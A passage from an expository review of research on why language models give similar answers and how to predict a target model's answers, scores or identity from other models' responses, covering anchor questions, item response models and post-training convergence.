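*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people, using 390 prompts in 13 languages that several people had already answered. It gave the same prompts to 23 open models. The average similarity was 0.750 between responses from two different models and 0.657 between responses from two people. Models' responses were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. Length may account for part of the gap, because the models' responses were about four times as long as the human ones. The paper rules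 out length as the explanation when comparing a model with itself, but does not repeat the check for pairs of different models.

All three papers used the same embedding model for the figures below, but different prompts and language models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Two responses being compared | Typical cosine similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
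| Same request, two people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, two models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, two models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, one model twice | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

How much models seem to agree depends on what their responses are compared with. A comparison with responses to unrelated requests shows only that models stay on topic, and a comparison with human responses shows whether models are more alike than people are. Predicting a target's answers requires knowing whether models share ideas, so the relevant comparison is with responses that contain different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the least similar pairs of models are about as alike as responses with different ideas, while the most similar pairs are clearly closer.

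Counting the ideas directly is even more useful. When 15 models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. In 2,150 responses from Jiang and colleagues' data, the share was 90.2%. Their paper described a second group of metaphors, about weaving, but these made up only 3.3%.

But time is an unusually predictable topic. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the main idea in metaphors about twelve topics. The most common idea for each topic accounted for 39% of responses on average, ranging from 23% for nature to about 72% for change. A predictor that always named the most common idea would be right about that often, well below the 63% for one-word answers. The 39% figure depends on how broadly one defines an idea.

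### Similar gist, different details

Embeddings also miss some of what readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with the similarity of whole-response embeddings, and at 0.61 with a measure that matched the responses sentence by sentence. Embeddings barely reflected how similar people found the responses in form, such as whether they used lists.

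Differences in how studies measure similarity may explain why they disagree about whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) used embeddings and found that models grew more similar over three years. Qiu and colleagues compared open models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026. The distance between models fell by 10% when measured with whole-response embeddings, but rose by 9.6% when measured by sentence matching. The general content of responses seems to be converging while the specific points diverge.

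Each model also became more consistent with itself on most of the 25 measures in the study. Current models differed most clearly in how they opened and closed a response. A target model's own earlier responses should therefore help predict features of its writing that other models' responses can't.

### Telling models apart by their answers

Even one-word answers are enough to identify a model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) counted how often each of 94 models from the census gave each answer. Given a new set of answers, the method chooses the model most likely to have produced them. With one answer to each of 40 questions, it picked the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Accuracy was 54.5% with ten questions and 98.4% with all 96.

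This is possible even though models agree on most answers, because their departures from the consensus are often stable. Claude Fable 5, for example, said gouda in all eight tries when asked for a cheese, while the usual answer was cheddar. The method estimates the probability that model m gives answer a to a question as

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V),

where n is the number of times the model gave that answer before, N is its total number of recorded answers to the question, and V is the number of different answers from all models plus one. The tests used six recorded answers per question. If all six were gouda, the estimate is 6.1/(6 + 0.1V), compared with 0.1/(6 + 0.1V) for a model that never said gouda. One new answer of gouda therefore favours the first model by 61 to 1. The answer "oak" favours hardly anyone, since almost every model gives it.

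The method multiplies these ratios across questions, so two such answers favour a model by 3,721 to 1. Even Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, gave something other than the most common answer 21% of the time, or about eight times in 40 questions. Rarer answers also help identify a model. On 66 of the questions, the method identified the model from 40 answers 92% of the time, compared with 76% for counting matches with each model's most common answers.

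These habits persist across days and, to a lesser extent, across instructions. Parikh retested 14 models on a later day, asking 31 questions twice, and identified the models 98% of the time. Adding the instruction "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." reduced accuracy to 86%.

Other models' answers can therefore help predict a target model's common answers, but predicting most of its unusual ones requires a record of the target's own answers. Models from the same family can help a little with these, because in the census they shared particular rare answers more often than expected from how often they gave unusual answers in general.

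The same method can check whether a row in a response matrix belongs to the right model. Parikh tested 96 services offering open models, and 92 gave answers that best matched the model they advertised. One sold as Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemma 4 instead. Its responses also named the model as Gemma 4, and it billed for exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would use, although the provider said it was serving Llama. Anyone who had collected reference answers from that service would probably have gotten them from the wrong model.

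## Building a predictor from other models' answers

Predictors range from copying the reference models' most common answer to estimating hidden abilities for every model in the response matrix. More complex methods need more data and don't always predict better, so the choice of method depends largely on which answers are available.

| Method | Answers needed from the target | Other data needed | Suits |
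|---|---|---|---|
| Majority or mean | None | Reference models' answers to the new question | A target that nobody can query yet |
| Closest reference model | About ten | Reference models' answers to the same ten questions and the new one | A large and varied set of reference models |
| Similar-question lookup | A large store of past answers | A way to measure similarity of meaning | A new question that no other model has answered |
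| Anchor questions | Ten or more | Every reference model's answers to the whole test | Predicting hundreds of answers on a fixed test |
| Item response and latent-factor models | Some, on questions already in the matrix | Many reference answers, possibly with gaps | Filling in gaps and comparing models |

### The majority or the mean

If the response matrix holds sampled answers, this predictor counts the reference models' answers to the new question and predicts the most common one. If the matrix holds probabilities, it averages them and predicts the answer with the highest mean. The two rules can give different predictions. Suppose three reference models say yes with probabilities 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of the three favour yes, but the mean probability of yes is 0.40, so averaging predicts no.

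Near-copies distort both rules. If a pool contains two unrelated models and ten models adapted from the same Llama model, the Llama family decides almost every vote. Averaging within each family first, and then across families, prevents this.

This method makes the same prediction for every target, so its accuracy depends on how typical the target's answers are. Vivek and colleagues tested it on the six classification tasks described earlier, five of which have only two possible answers. They used ten of their 87 combinations of model and prompt as references and predicted the other 77. The answer favored by the mean of the ten matched the target's preferred answer 60% of the time, compared with 54% for copying one reference at random. These figures are probably low partly because the mix of models was unusual, with 27 models fine-tuned for each task and 60 combinations in which a general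 model relied on a prompt alone.

### The closest reference model

A few answers from the target model improve the prediction a lot. The procedure is to ask the target some test questions, find the reference model whose stored answers are most similar, and use that model's answers to all other questions as the predictions. If the answers are recorded as probabilities, the most similar model is the one whose probabilities have the smallest total difference from the target's.

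In Vivek and colleagues' tests, choosing the closest model by comparing answers to ten random questions raised accuracy from 60% to 79%. Comparing answers to the entire dataset raised it only to 81%.

Ten questions can be enough to choose a reference model, even though the choice will often be wrong. Suppose one reference model matches the target on 85% of questions and another on 75%. If each test question gets one answer and matches are independent, the second model will have more matches on ten questions about 20% of the time, and the two will tie about 19% of the time. But choosing the second model lowers the match rate by only ten percentage points. A model that matches the target on half of all questions would beat the 85% model only about 2% of the time.

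Instead of copying one model, a predictor can learn how much weight to give each. It predicts the target's result on question z as

w₀ + w₁x₁(z) + w₂x₂(z) + … + w_M x_M(z),

where x₁(z) is the first reference model's result on the question, and so on for all M models. The weights come from a regression on the questions that the target has answered. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, fitted such weights for each target from 50 questions and at least 63 reference models. With more weights than questions, ordinary regression could fit the 50 answers perfectly in countless ways, most of them useless on other questions. They therefore used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights.

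They used the weights to estimate the target's total score, correcting for the predictor's errors. Suppose a target has answered 50 of 1,000 questions and got 60% of them right. The weights predict 62% on those 50 and 66% on the other 950. The estimate starts from the actual 60% and adds the difference between the two predictions, multiplied by the share of questions still unanswered: 60 + 0.95 × (66 − 62) = 63.8%. If the weights overestimate both groups by the same amount, the errors cancel.

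### Similar-question lookup

Lookup uses the target's own past answers. Ho (2024), in *Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations*, applied it to questions that ask whether a model would say a given statement, such as "It's important to be kind to others". The program finds the K stored statements whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that of the new one. The prediction is

(s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + s_K y_K) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K),

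where s₁ is the similarity of the closest stored statement and y₁ is the log-probability of the target's answer to it.

The weights often make little difference. For a statement about living on the edge, three of the stored neighbours that Ho lists have similarities of 0.885, 0.882 and 0.880. Each gets almost exactly a third of the weight, so the result is close to a plain average. On ordinary persona statements, lookup was generally more accurate than copying another model.

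Looking up answers to similar questions works better for predicting opinions than for predicting factual answers. "Is 7 a prime number?" and "Is 9 a prime number?" are nearly identical in wording and topic, but an accurate model answers yes to the first and no to the second. For factual questions, similar questions are better for predicting whether the target will be correct than which answer it will give.

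Evidence for this comes from routers, programs that send each question to the model most likely to answer it well. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares simple lookup with eleven other routers on how well they rank models that answer a question correctly above models that don't. On one benchmark, lookup scored 0.768 and the others scored between 0.762 and 0.772. Across five benchmarks, trained routers improved on lookup by at most 0.006.

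Lookup may succeed mainly by recognising the type of question. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that, of the 100 stored questions closest to each new one, an average of 95.5% in one collection and 97.3% in another belonged to the new question's family. Choosing the model with the best average on that family worked almost as well as lookup. A lookup predictor is therefore worth comparing with the target's average on the same type of question, which can be calculated without embeddings.

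### Anchor questions

Vivek and colleagues introduced the anchor-question method. It relies on the redundancy described earlier, the two to seven patterns behind each table of 87 rows (its approximate rank). If so many questions move together from model to model, a few of them should be enough to estimate the rest. The method has five steps:

1. Take the probability p that each reference model gives to the correct answer on each question, and convert it to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, where a straight line would overshoot, but logits have no limits.
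2. For every pair of questions, calculate the correlation between their logits across the reference models.
3. Choose the anchors so that the other questions correlate as strongly as possible with their closest anchor. The algorithm treats 1 minus the correlation as a distance, divides the questions into groups and picks each group's medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others.
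4. For each remaining question, fit a straight line that predicts its logit from the logit of its anchor.
5. Ask the target only the anchor questions, read its other logits off the lines and convert them back to probabilities.

The method predicts which answer the target will choose by fitting a line for each possible answer and picking the answer with the highest predicted probability. It can work without an answer key by calculating the correlations for each possible answer and averaging them.

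In the small example below, question A is the anchor. It skips the logit step for clarity.

| | Question A (anchor) | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reference model 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Reference model 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Reference model 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Target | 0.5 | ? |

The probability on B is always 0.1 higher than on A, so the fitted line is B = A + 0.1, which predicts 0.6 for the target. Fitting the line to logits instead gives 0.63, a small difference. But for a target at 0.95 on A, the line fitted to probabilities predicts an impossible 1.05, while the logit version predicts 0.98.

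In the paper's best-known example, Vivek and colleagues predicted how Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, would classify 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They chose 30 anchors using 60 reference combinations, then ran Falcon-7B on only those 30. Their estimates for the other 842 sentences were off by 0.09 on average, and 92% of them gave the same classification as Falcon-7B.

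Most results were less accurate. On the same sentences, the method averaged 84% accuracy with ten randomly drawn references and 100 anchors, with a standard deviation of 11 points. With 60 references and 30 anchors, it predicted 76% of the answers OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave when asked whether two questions mean the same thing.

Raising the number of anchors from 10 to 100 increased average accuracy across the six tasks only from 80% to 81%. One likely reason is that each prediction uses only one of them. Copying the closest reference model was right 79% of the time with ten questions, so fitting lines improved accuracy very little on average. The improvement was largest on the one task with three possible answers, where anchors reached 79% and copying 71%.

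### Total scores from a few questions

Anchors can also be used to estimate a total score, most simply by averaging the target's results on them, weighting each by the number of questions in its group. In one example with film reviews, three weighted anchors identified the better of two models 84% of the time, compared with 67% for three random sentences.

Later researchers disagree about how much the choice of questions matters. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each 50 questions per target model. Their baseline estimated a model's score as its plain average on 50 random questions. Using a ridge regression to predict the total score from random questions reduced the baseline's error by 37%. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets raised the reduction to 42%. A more elaborate method, which chooses questions by clustering, reduced the error by only 30%. Zhang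 and colleagues concluded that the regression matters much more than how the questions are chosen.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) found that choosing questions carefully still helps. Their method adds one question at a time, favoring those that are informative about the total score but overlap little with those already chosen. They combined this with a regression that also considers pairs of questions, since getting two particular questions right may be more informative than the two results taken separately. The combination beat the other methods they tested when they had 30 or 50 reference models, but did poorly with very few.

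In both papers, regression improved on a weighted average, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it also improved estimates from Vivek and colleagues' anchors. Neither result establishes how to choose questions for predicting individual answers. Errors on individual questions can cancel in the total, so a set of questions can give a good estimate of the score even when many of the predicted answers are wrong.

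### Item response models

Item response theory comes from the design of school and university tests. It explains a table of right and wrong answers by giving each model an ability and each question a difficulty. In the one-parameter version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β is how easy the question is. The two-parameter version adds a number a, the question's discrimination:

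P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ + β)).

A question sharply separates strong models from weak ones when a is large, but when a is near 0, every model has about the same chance of answering it correctly.

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) describes how to use such a model for prediction. The method first fits the question parameters to the reference models' records. It then holds them fixed, tests the target on a few questions, and estimates the target's ability as the value that makes its results most likely. That estimate gives the target's probability of success on every other question.

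For example, suppose three questions have β values of 1, 0 and −1, and the target gets two of them right. In the one-parameter version, the most likely ability is θ = 0.8, where the expected number of correct answers is also two. The target's chance of success is then 79% on a question with β = 0.5 and 23% on one with β = −2. Which two questions the target got right affects the ability estimate only in the two-parameter version, where success on a more discriminating question counts for more.

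The length of a model's reasoning can improve the estimate of its ability. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave four mathematics tests to more than 80 open models and recorded how much each wrote before answering. More capable models tended to write more. A statistical model that used both correctness and length predicted results on unseen questions better than one that used correctness alone. This method helps only if the target model's reasoning is visible.

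### Predicting which wrong answer

The one- and two-parameter formulas predict whether an answer is correct, but not which wrong option the target would choose. Predicting the option requires a model for unordered categories. The standard one is the nominal response model, which the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published in 1972. It gives each option k its own two parameters:

P(option k) = e^(a_k θ + c_k) / the sum of e^(a_h θ + c_h) over all options h.

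Here c_k is the option's general appeal, and a_k controls how that appeal changes with ability. With two options, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model, as *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015) notes.

In this invented example, the correct option has a = 1 and c = 0, a tempting wrong option has a = 0 and c = 0.5, and a crude mistake has a = −1 and c = −0.5.

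| Ability θ | Correct option | Tempting wrong option | Crude mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| 0 | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| 2 | 81% | 18% | 1% |

A weak model usually makes a crude mistake, while a middling one usually chooses a tempting wrong option. Which wrong option a model chooses is therefore evidence about its ability, and this evidence is lost if we record only whether each answer was right.

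In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 189 language models and 31,554 questions. They added terms for each model's preference for certain answer positions, how concentrated its probabilities are, and how it guesses when a question is too hard. They then hid a fifth of the table's cells at a time and predicted them from the rest.

Their model correctly predicted the chosen option for 70.7% of the hidden cells, compared with 67.0% for Bock's original formula. The best model of right and wrong answers reached 64.3%, even though the researchers used other models' choices to divide its probability of a wrong answer among the wrong options, according to how often each appeared in the visible cells. The advantage was much smaller for predicting only correctness, 84.0% against 82.3%. So recording the chosen options is most useful for predicting the options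 themselves.

Fei and colleagues also estimated each new model's ability using only its answers to the questions it missed. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking based on all the models' answers.

The method needs comparable probabilities for the options. Fei and colleagues read them from the first token of each answer, with reasoning turned off. Models that reason before answering would need repeated sampling instead. The method also gives each language model a single ability value, which ignores differences in its ability across subjects such as mathematics and common knowledge.

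### More than one ability

With a single ability, a stronger model has a better chance on every question, except those that don't discriminate at all. Real models have uneven strengths. Latent-factor models allow for this by giving each model several abilities and each question a weight for each of them. With two abilities, the logit of the chance of success becomes

α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ − β,

where β is now the question's difficulty. Suppose model A has abilities of 2 in mathematics and 0 in common sense, and model B has the reverse. On a question with β = 1 that depends only on mathematics (α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0), A has a 73% chance and B 27%. On a common-sense question of the same difficulty, the chances are reversed.

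A few factors can be enough even for a very large table. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) describes a three-factor model of 5,055 language models and 858 questions. The paper calls the factors quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions, based on the questions that weigh most heavily on each.

The same approach works for benchmark scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* examined a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with many scores missing. A program fills each gap with a guess, finds the few patterns that best describe the completed table, replaces the guesses with the values those patterns imply, and repeats. Using two patterns gave the smallest error on scores that the researchers had hidden. The second pattern contrasts long-document and coding benchmarks with web-search and competition-mathematics benchmarks. It measures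 which of these groups a model does relatively better on rather than its overall ability, and some Claude models from 2024 and 2025 rank above GPT-5.5 on it.

### Habits that pass for ability

Another way to represent uneven strengths is to place models and questions on a shared map. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, did this for 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method, the latent space item response model, starts from the one-parameter formula and subtracts a distance from the logit:

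logit of P(correct) = θ + β − the distance between the model and the question on the map.

If θ + β is 2, a model at distance 0.5 from a question has an 82% chance of answering it correctly, and a model at distance 2.5 has a 38% chance. The fitting procedure uses only right and wrong results, and places models near the questions on which they do better than expected from their overall ability.

Within many tasks, the map grouped questions by their correct answer rather than by subject or skill. On a task about following directions, for example, the 145 questions whose answer is "no" formed one cluster and the 105 whose answer is "yes" formed another.

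Two models' results on another task, about who is lying, show why. The task has 122 questions with the answer "yes" and 128 with the answer "no". BgGPT got every "yes" question right and every "no" question wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their scores were 49% and 51%, so a predictor that gives each model a single ability level would treat them as almost identical. It would give both about an even chance on a typical question, even though their results were opposite on all 250 questions and each followed a simple rule.

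A model that tends to answer "yes" looks capable whenever "yes" is usually correct. If the task had 200 "yes" questions and 50 "no" questions, BgGPT's rule would score 80% and Hebrew-Gemma's 20%. An item response model would therefore estimate a much higher ability for BgGPT and predict that it would do well on a set of "no" questions, all of which it would get wrong.

Luo and colleagues measured such tendencies by adding a term for how much better or worse each model does when a particular answer is correct. Leaving these terms out of the score moved half of all models by at least 61 places in the ranking. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 396th place to 814th, and a Llama model trained on output from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 344th to 97th. The two models' totals differed by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of them was right.

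The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily a better measure of ability, because the terms combine a model's habits with any real difference in how well it handles questions with different answers. In a separate test of 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared scoring by option letter with scoring by the full text of the options. Removing letter preferences from the letter-based scores should have brought the two rankings closer together, but their correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

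The predictor should include these habits, because the target model will presumably repeat them on new questions. They cause errors only when an evaluator treats the score as a measure of ability, or when the new questions have a different mix of correct answers.

The map also improved predictions beyond what these habits explained. In a group of 100 models, Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the results. They predicted the hidden results from each model's tendencies on every combination of task and correct answer, then predicted them again with the map added. Judging by the reported log losses, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true results rose from about 70% to 72%. The gain was small but appeared in all ten repetitions. Every model and question with a hidden result also had visible results, so the test doesn't cover an entirely new target.

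### When models have answered different questions

Correlations and anchors require models that have answered the same questions, but the method from Helm and colleagues can compare models that have answered different ones. It averages the similarity of two models' responses over every pair of questions, weighting each pair by how similar its questions are.

For example, suppose model A has answered one question and model B has answered two others. B's first question has a similarity of 0.9 to A's question, and the responses have a similarity of 0.8. For B's second question, these similarities are 0.1 and 0.2. The models' similarity is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.74, of which the first pair contributes 0.72.

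The method converts these similarities into distances, places the models on a map that preserves the distances as well as possible, and fits a regression that predicts benchmark score from position on the map. It can therefore estimate a target model's score on a benchmark it has not been run on.

Using the models' responses helps most when scores are scarce or come from mixed sources. Helm and colleagues compared this approach with filling gaps from the scores alone, as in the two-pattern method above. On a curated set of 93 models with half the benchmark results hidden, the average error was 0.104 with the responses and 0.105 with the scores alone. On 45 models from a community store of results, again with half hidden, the errors were 0.070 and 0.096. With only ten reference models and a fifth of the results visible, they rose to 0.108 and 0.144.

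### Choosing the reference models

The reference models should come from several families, because a predictor can only use patterns that appear among them. Vivek and colleagues fitted their lines on one family at a time and tested them on the others. Lines fitted on the fine-tuned BERT models transferred poorly to prompted models, while lines fitted on all families together had the lowest errors.

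A pattern can hold for only one kind of model. In one film-review sentence, labelled positive, viewers root for two characters and even like them, "though perhaps it's an emotion closer to pity". Prompted models that were more confident about other sentences tended to be less confident in the positive label here, but the fine-tuned models showed no such trend. In general, downward-sloping lines like this one transferred worse than upward-sloping lines, perhaps because a downward slope reflects a weakness in some models that stronger models don't share.

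The number of reference models also affects which method to use. This table gives the average accuracy in Vivek and colleagues' tests, in which each target answered ten questions.

| Reference models | Copying the closest | Anchor questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 76% |
| 10 | 79% | 80% |
| 30 | 83% | 82% |
| 50 | 84% | 82% |

Copying improves more than anchors do as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a close match. Anchors do slightly better with few references, since a line can predict answers that no single reference model gave.

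With few reference models, some questions correlate only by chance. If ten models' results on two unrelated questions are normally distributed, their correlation exceeds 0.8 about 0.3% of the time, so a question compared with 871 others would have two or three such matches by chance. In a smaller experiment with seven reference models, anchors ranked new models less accurately than random questions did on a test of obscure global statistics. Vivek and colleagues suspected that the correlations on that test were weak or accidental.

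The best reference models are those most like the target, but these are hard to find when the target differs from all earlier models. Zhang and colleagues found that predictions of total scores became much less accurate when the target was stronger than all the references.

The reference models can be free, though. Vivek and colleagues used ten open models to choose anchors for OpenAI's models, and on all six tasks they could rank OpenAI's models better with those anchors than with random questions. An evaluator can therefore run the whole test on open models and pay the target's developer only for the answers to the anchors.

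## Why models answer alike on ordinary questions

Call the logit of a model's probability of "yes" its leaning on a yes/no question. A simple way to explain agreement is to split the leaning of model m on question q into two parts:

x(m, q) = c(q) + d(m, q).

The shared part, c(q), is the same for every model, while the own part, d(m, q), differs between models. Suppose each model's own part is unrelated to the shared part and to the other models' own parts. The covariance of two models across questions is then

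Cov(x₁, x₂) = Var(c) + Cov(c, d₂) + Cov(d₁, c) + Cov(d₁, d₂) = Var(c),

because the other three terms are zero. If the own parts all have the same variance, each model's total variance is Var(c) + Var(d), and the correlation between two models is

r = Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(d)),

the shared variance divided by the total. With a shared variance of 3 and an own variance of 1, r is 0.75. It drops to 0.5 if the shared variance falls to 1, or if the own variance rises to 3.

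Polling several reference models helps because their own parts partly cancel. The average of k reference models has a correlation with the target of

Var(c) / √[(Var(c) + Var(d)) × (Var(c) + Var(d)/k)].

In the same example, this is 0.75 for one reference model and 0.82 for three. It cannot exceed 0.87 with any number of reference models, because part of the target's answers is specific to the target.

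Polling therefore gets worse when the shared part varies less or the parts specific to each model vary more. A fitted rule can also fail while the correlation stays the same. With one reference model, the best linear rule is the target's usual leaning plus 0.75 times the reference model's departure from its own usual leaning. If a new kind of question lowers every model's leaning by 4, the correlation is still 0.75, but the prediction falls by only 3.

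### The shared part in real data

Errors can be split in a similar way using results from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the study of rough estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.59 between models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. These correlations imply that about 59% of the variance in errors was common to the models, 32% was specific to each model but consistent across its answers, and 9% varied from one answer to the next.

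Errors can be correlated partly because of arithmetic. An error is the estimate minus the true value, and the true value is the same for every model, so two models that answered "one million" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The 15 models behaved somewhat similarly, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. But the correlation between models' average errors was still 0.60–0.69 after the researchers removed this trend.

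*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions about future events. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as causes, but the correlations don't show which of these is responsible.

Related models may also share something that other models lack. After Ali adjusted 24 models' results for overall ability, a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models had the highest correlations among the 276 pairs.

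To tell the possible causes apart, researchers have to change one and observe the effect. They have done this for only some of the causes.

| Possible cause | What researchers changed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The languages in a small model's training text | Whether this changes its answers |
| A tempting wrong option | Nothing, they compared existing questions | How far agreement would fall without it |
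| Post-training | The fine-tuning examples for one 8-billion-parameter model | Whether much larger training sets have the same effect |
| Other models' outputs | Whether a small model learned from a larger one | How much of the agreement between leading chatbots comes from this |
| Internal representations | The internal state of single models | Whether similar representations make two models agree |

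### Overlapping pretraining text

Developers train their models on much of the same public web, and models trained on the same text make very similar predictions even when their architectures differ. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order and measured the log-probabilities the models gave to words in new sentences. From training step 80 of 4,000 onwards, these log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 between models, including models with different architectures.

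Three simple properties of the text explained most of the variance (up to 98%) in the models' log-probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the previous few words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Models trained on two different text collections also developed in the same way, first matching the frequencies of single words and then those of longer and longer sequences.

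This experiment changed the architecture and kept the training text fixed. It shows that architecture made little difference, but not how much agreement would fall if the models had learned from different text. Predicting the next word of a sentence is also a much narrower task than choosing one of many acceptable answers.

In *Double Trouble* (2026), adding a second language to the training data of a 310-million-parameter model changed how it represented the relations between English concepts. This change was larger than the differences between English-only models with different random seeds. However, the experiment used only one training run for each added language and didn't test the models' answers.

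Models from different countries seem to agree at least as much as models from the same country. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), when models and people each picked 14 sentences from a typical document, two models had about 8.7 in common and two people about 4.1. After adjustment for sentence position and length, pairs of models from different countries agreed slightly more than pairs from the same country. This is evidence against national differences in training text as an explanation for how much models agree, but all the developers could still be using much of the same international web.

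### Questions with one attractive wrong answer

Some agreement comes from the question itself. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) describes a question about Scrum, a method for organising software projects, on which two rules in the official guide supported different answers. Every model followed the more specific rule and chose "Next Sprint Backlog", although the answer key listed "Product Backlog", based on the general rule. The wording alone could lead models to the same answer here, even if they had little else in common.

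People without special training also tended to choose the same wrong option when they answered incorrectly in *DialToM* (2026), which tested whether people and models could work out what speakers in a dialogue were thinking and what would happen next. People don't go through pretraining or fine-tuning, so the wrong options themselves probably attracted them.

Wrong options that nearly match the right answer may mislead only models that understand the question. *ADAGE* (2026) tested 14 models on analogies in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, their errors were spread almost evenly over the three types of wrong option. In Arabic and Japanese, more of their errors were options that nearly matched the right answer, especially among stronger models. This could be one reason more accurate models share more errors.

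The paper also reports that the most popular wrong option received 53–65% of the wrong answers, depending on the language, and compares this with a chance rate of 33%. As with the Colombian law questions, the chance rate for the most popular option is higher than 33%. For example, it is 56% when five models answer wrongly.

Tempting wrong options probably don't explain all shared errors. After Tieman and Markou adjusted for these options, pairs of models still failed together more often than expected, though hard questions may explain some of this. A direct test would replace the tempting options and measure agreement again.

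### Post-training

Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning moved models furthest towards common answers, and in two other studies much of the convergence also happened at this stage. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled four OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models' responses to 100 open-ended requests after each stage of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between a model's own responses was already above 0.7 for most requests, and later stages raised it only modestly. Because this measure compares each model only with itself, it is only weak evidence that different models agree.

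Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on different data, made up of 950 general examples and 30 that taught it how to present a metaphor. The 30 didn't include the five topics in the test or the images models usually choose for them. The fine-tuned model still had a favourite image for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though its metaphors for hope were more varied. The fine-tuning examples hadn't supplied these favourites, so they probably came from pretraining.

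Further training runs added one metaphor for each topic. The added image appeared in 48–92% of new responses if it was already the model's most common image for that topic, but in only 1–12% if it was the sixth most common. Training on food metaphors, such as one comparing time to a sandwich, did not lead the model to use them, and river remained the most common image for time at 48%.

Fine-tuning can introduce a new favourite as well as amplify an existing one, although the paper concludes that it can only amplify. In the paper's own results, the model learned an implausible metaphor for time when the researchers repeated it five to seven times, even though the copies made up less than 1% of the training examples. Commercial fine-tuning sets can contain millions of examples, so they could introduce new favourites too.

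"Serendipity", which the OLMo model chose only after fine-tuning, may be one of these. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of these, a simulated tool for producing random words returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. To confirm that these examples caused the preference, someone would have to retrain the model without them.

Base models can agree with each other even without fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models a text beginning "Sure! Happy to help." and had them complete a metaphor. These were their most common images:

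| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

All three models had the same favourite for two of the five topics. Pretraining can therefore produce agreement between models from different developers, although five topics are too few to say how much. Qwen's pretraining text may also have included chatbot-style responses.

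Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in random choices. They gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models 15 tasks, such as naming a digit or rolling a die, and started the model's reply in 100 ways, such as with a drum roll or "According to my calculations". The base models' answers depended heavily on this opening. After supervised fine-tuning, the opening made little difference, and the answers were close to those the base model had given with one of the openings. Later training mostly increased the frequency of answers that were already common.

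Samanta and colleagues searched the OLMo base model's answer patterns for the closest match to the fine-tuned Tülu model's answers, and found one that resembled them. This suggests that the two models share a tendency, but because the search used Tülu's answers, it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them in advance.

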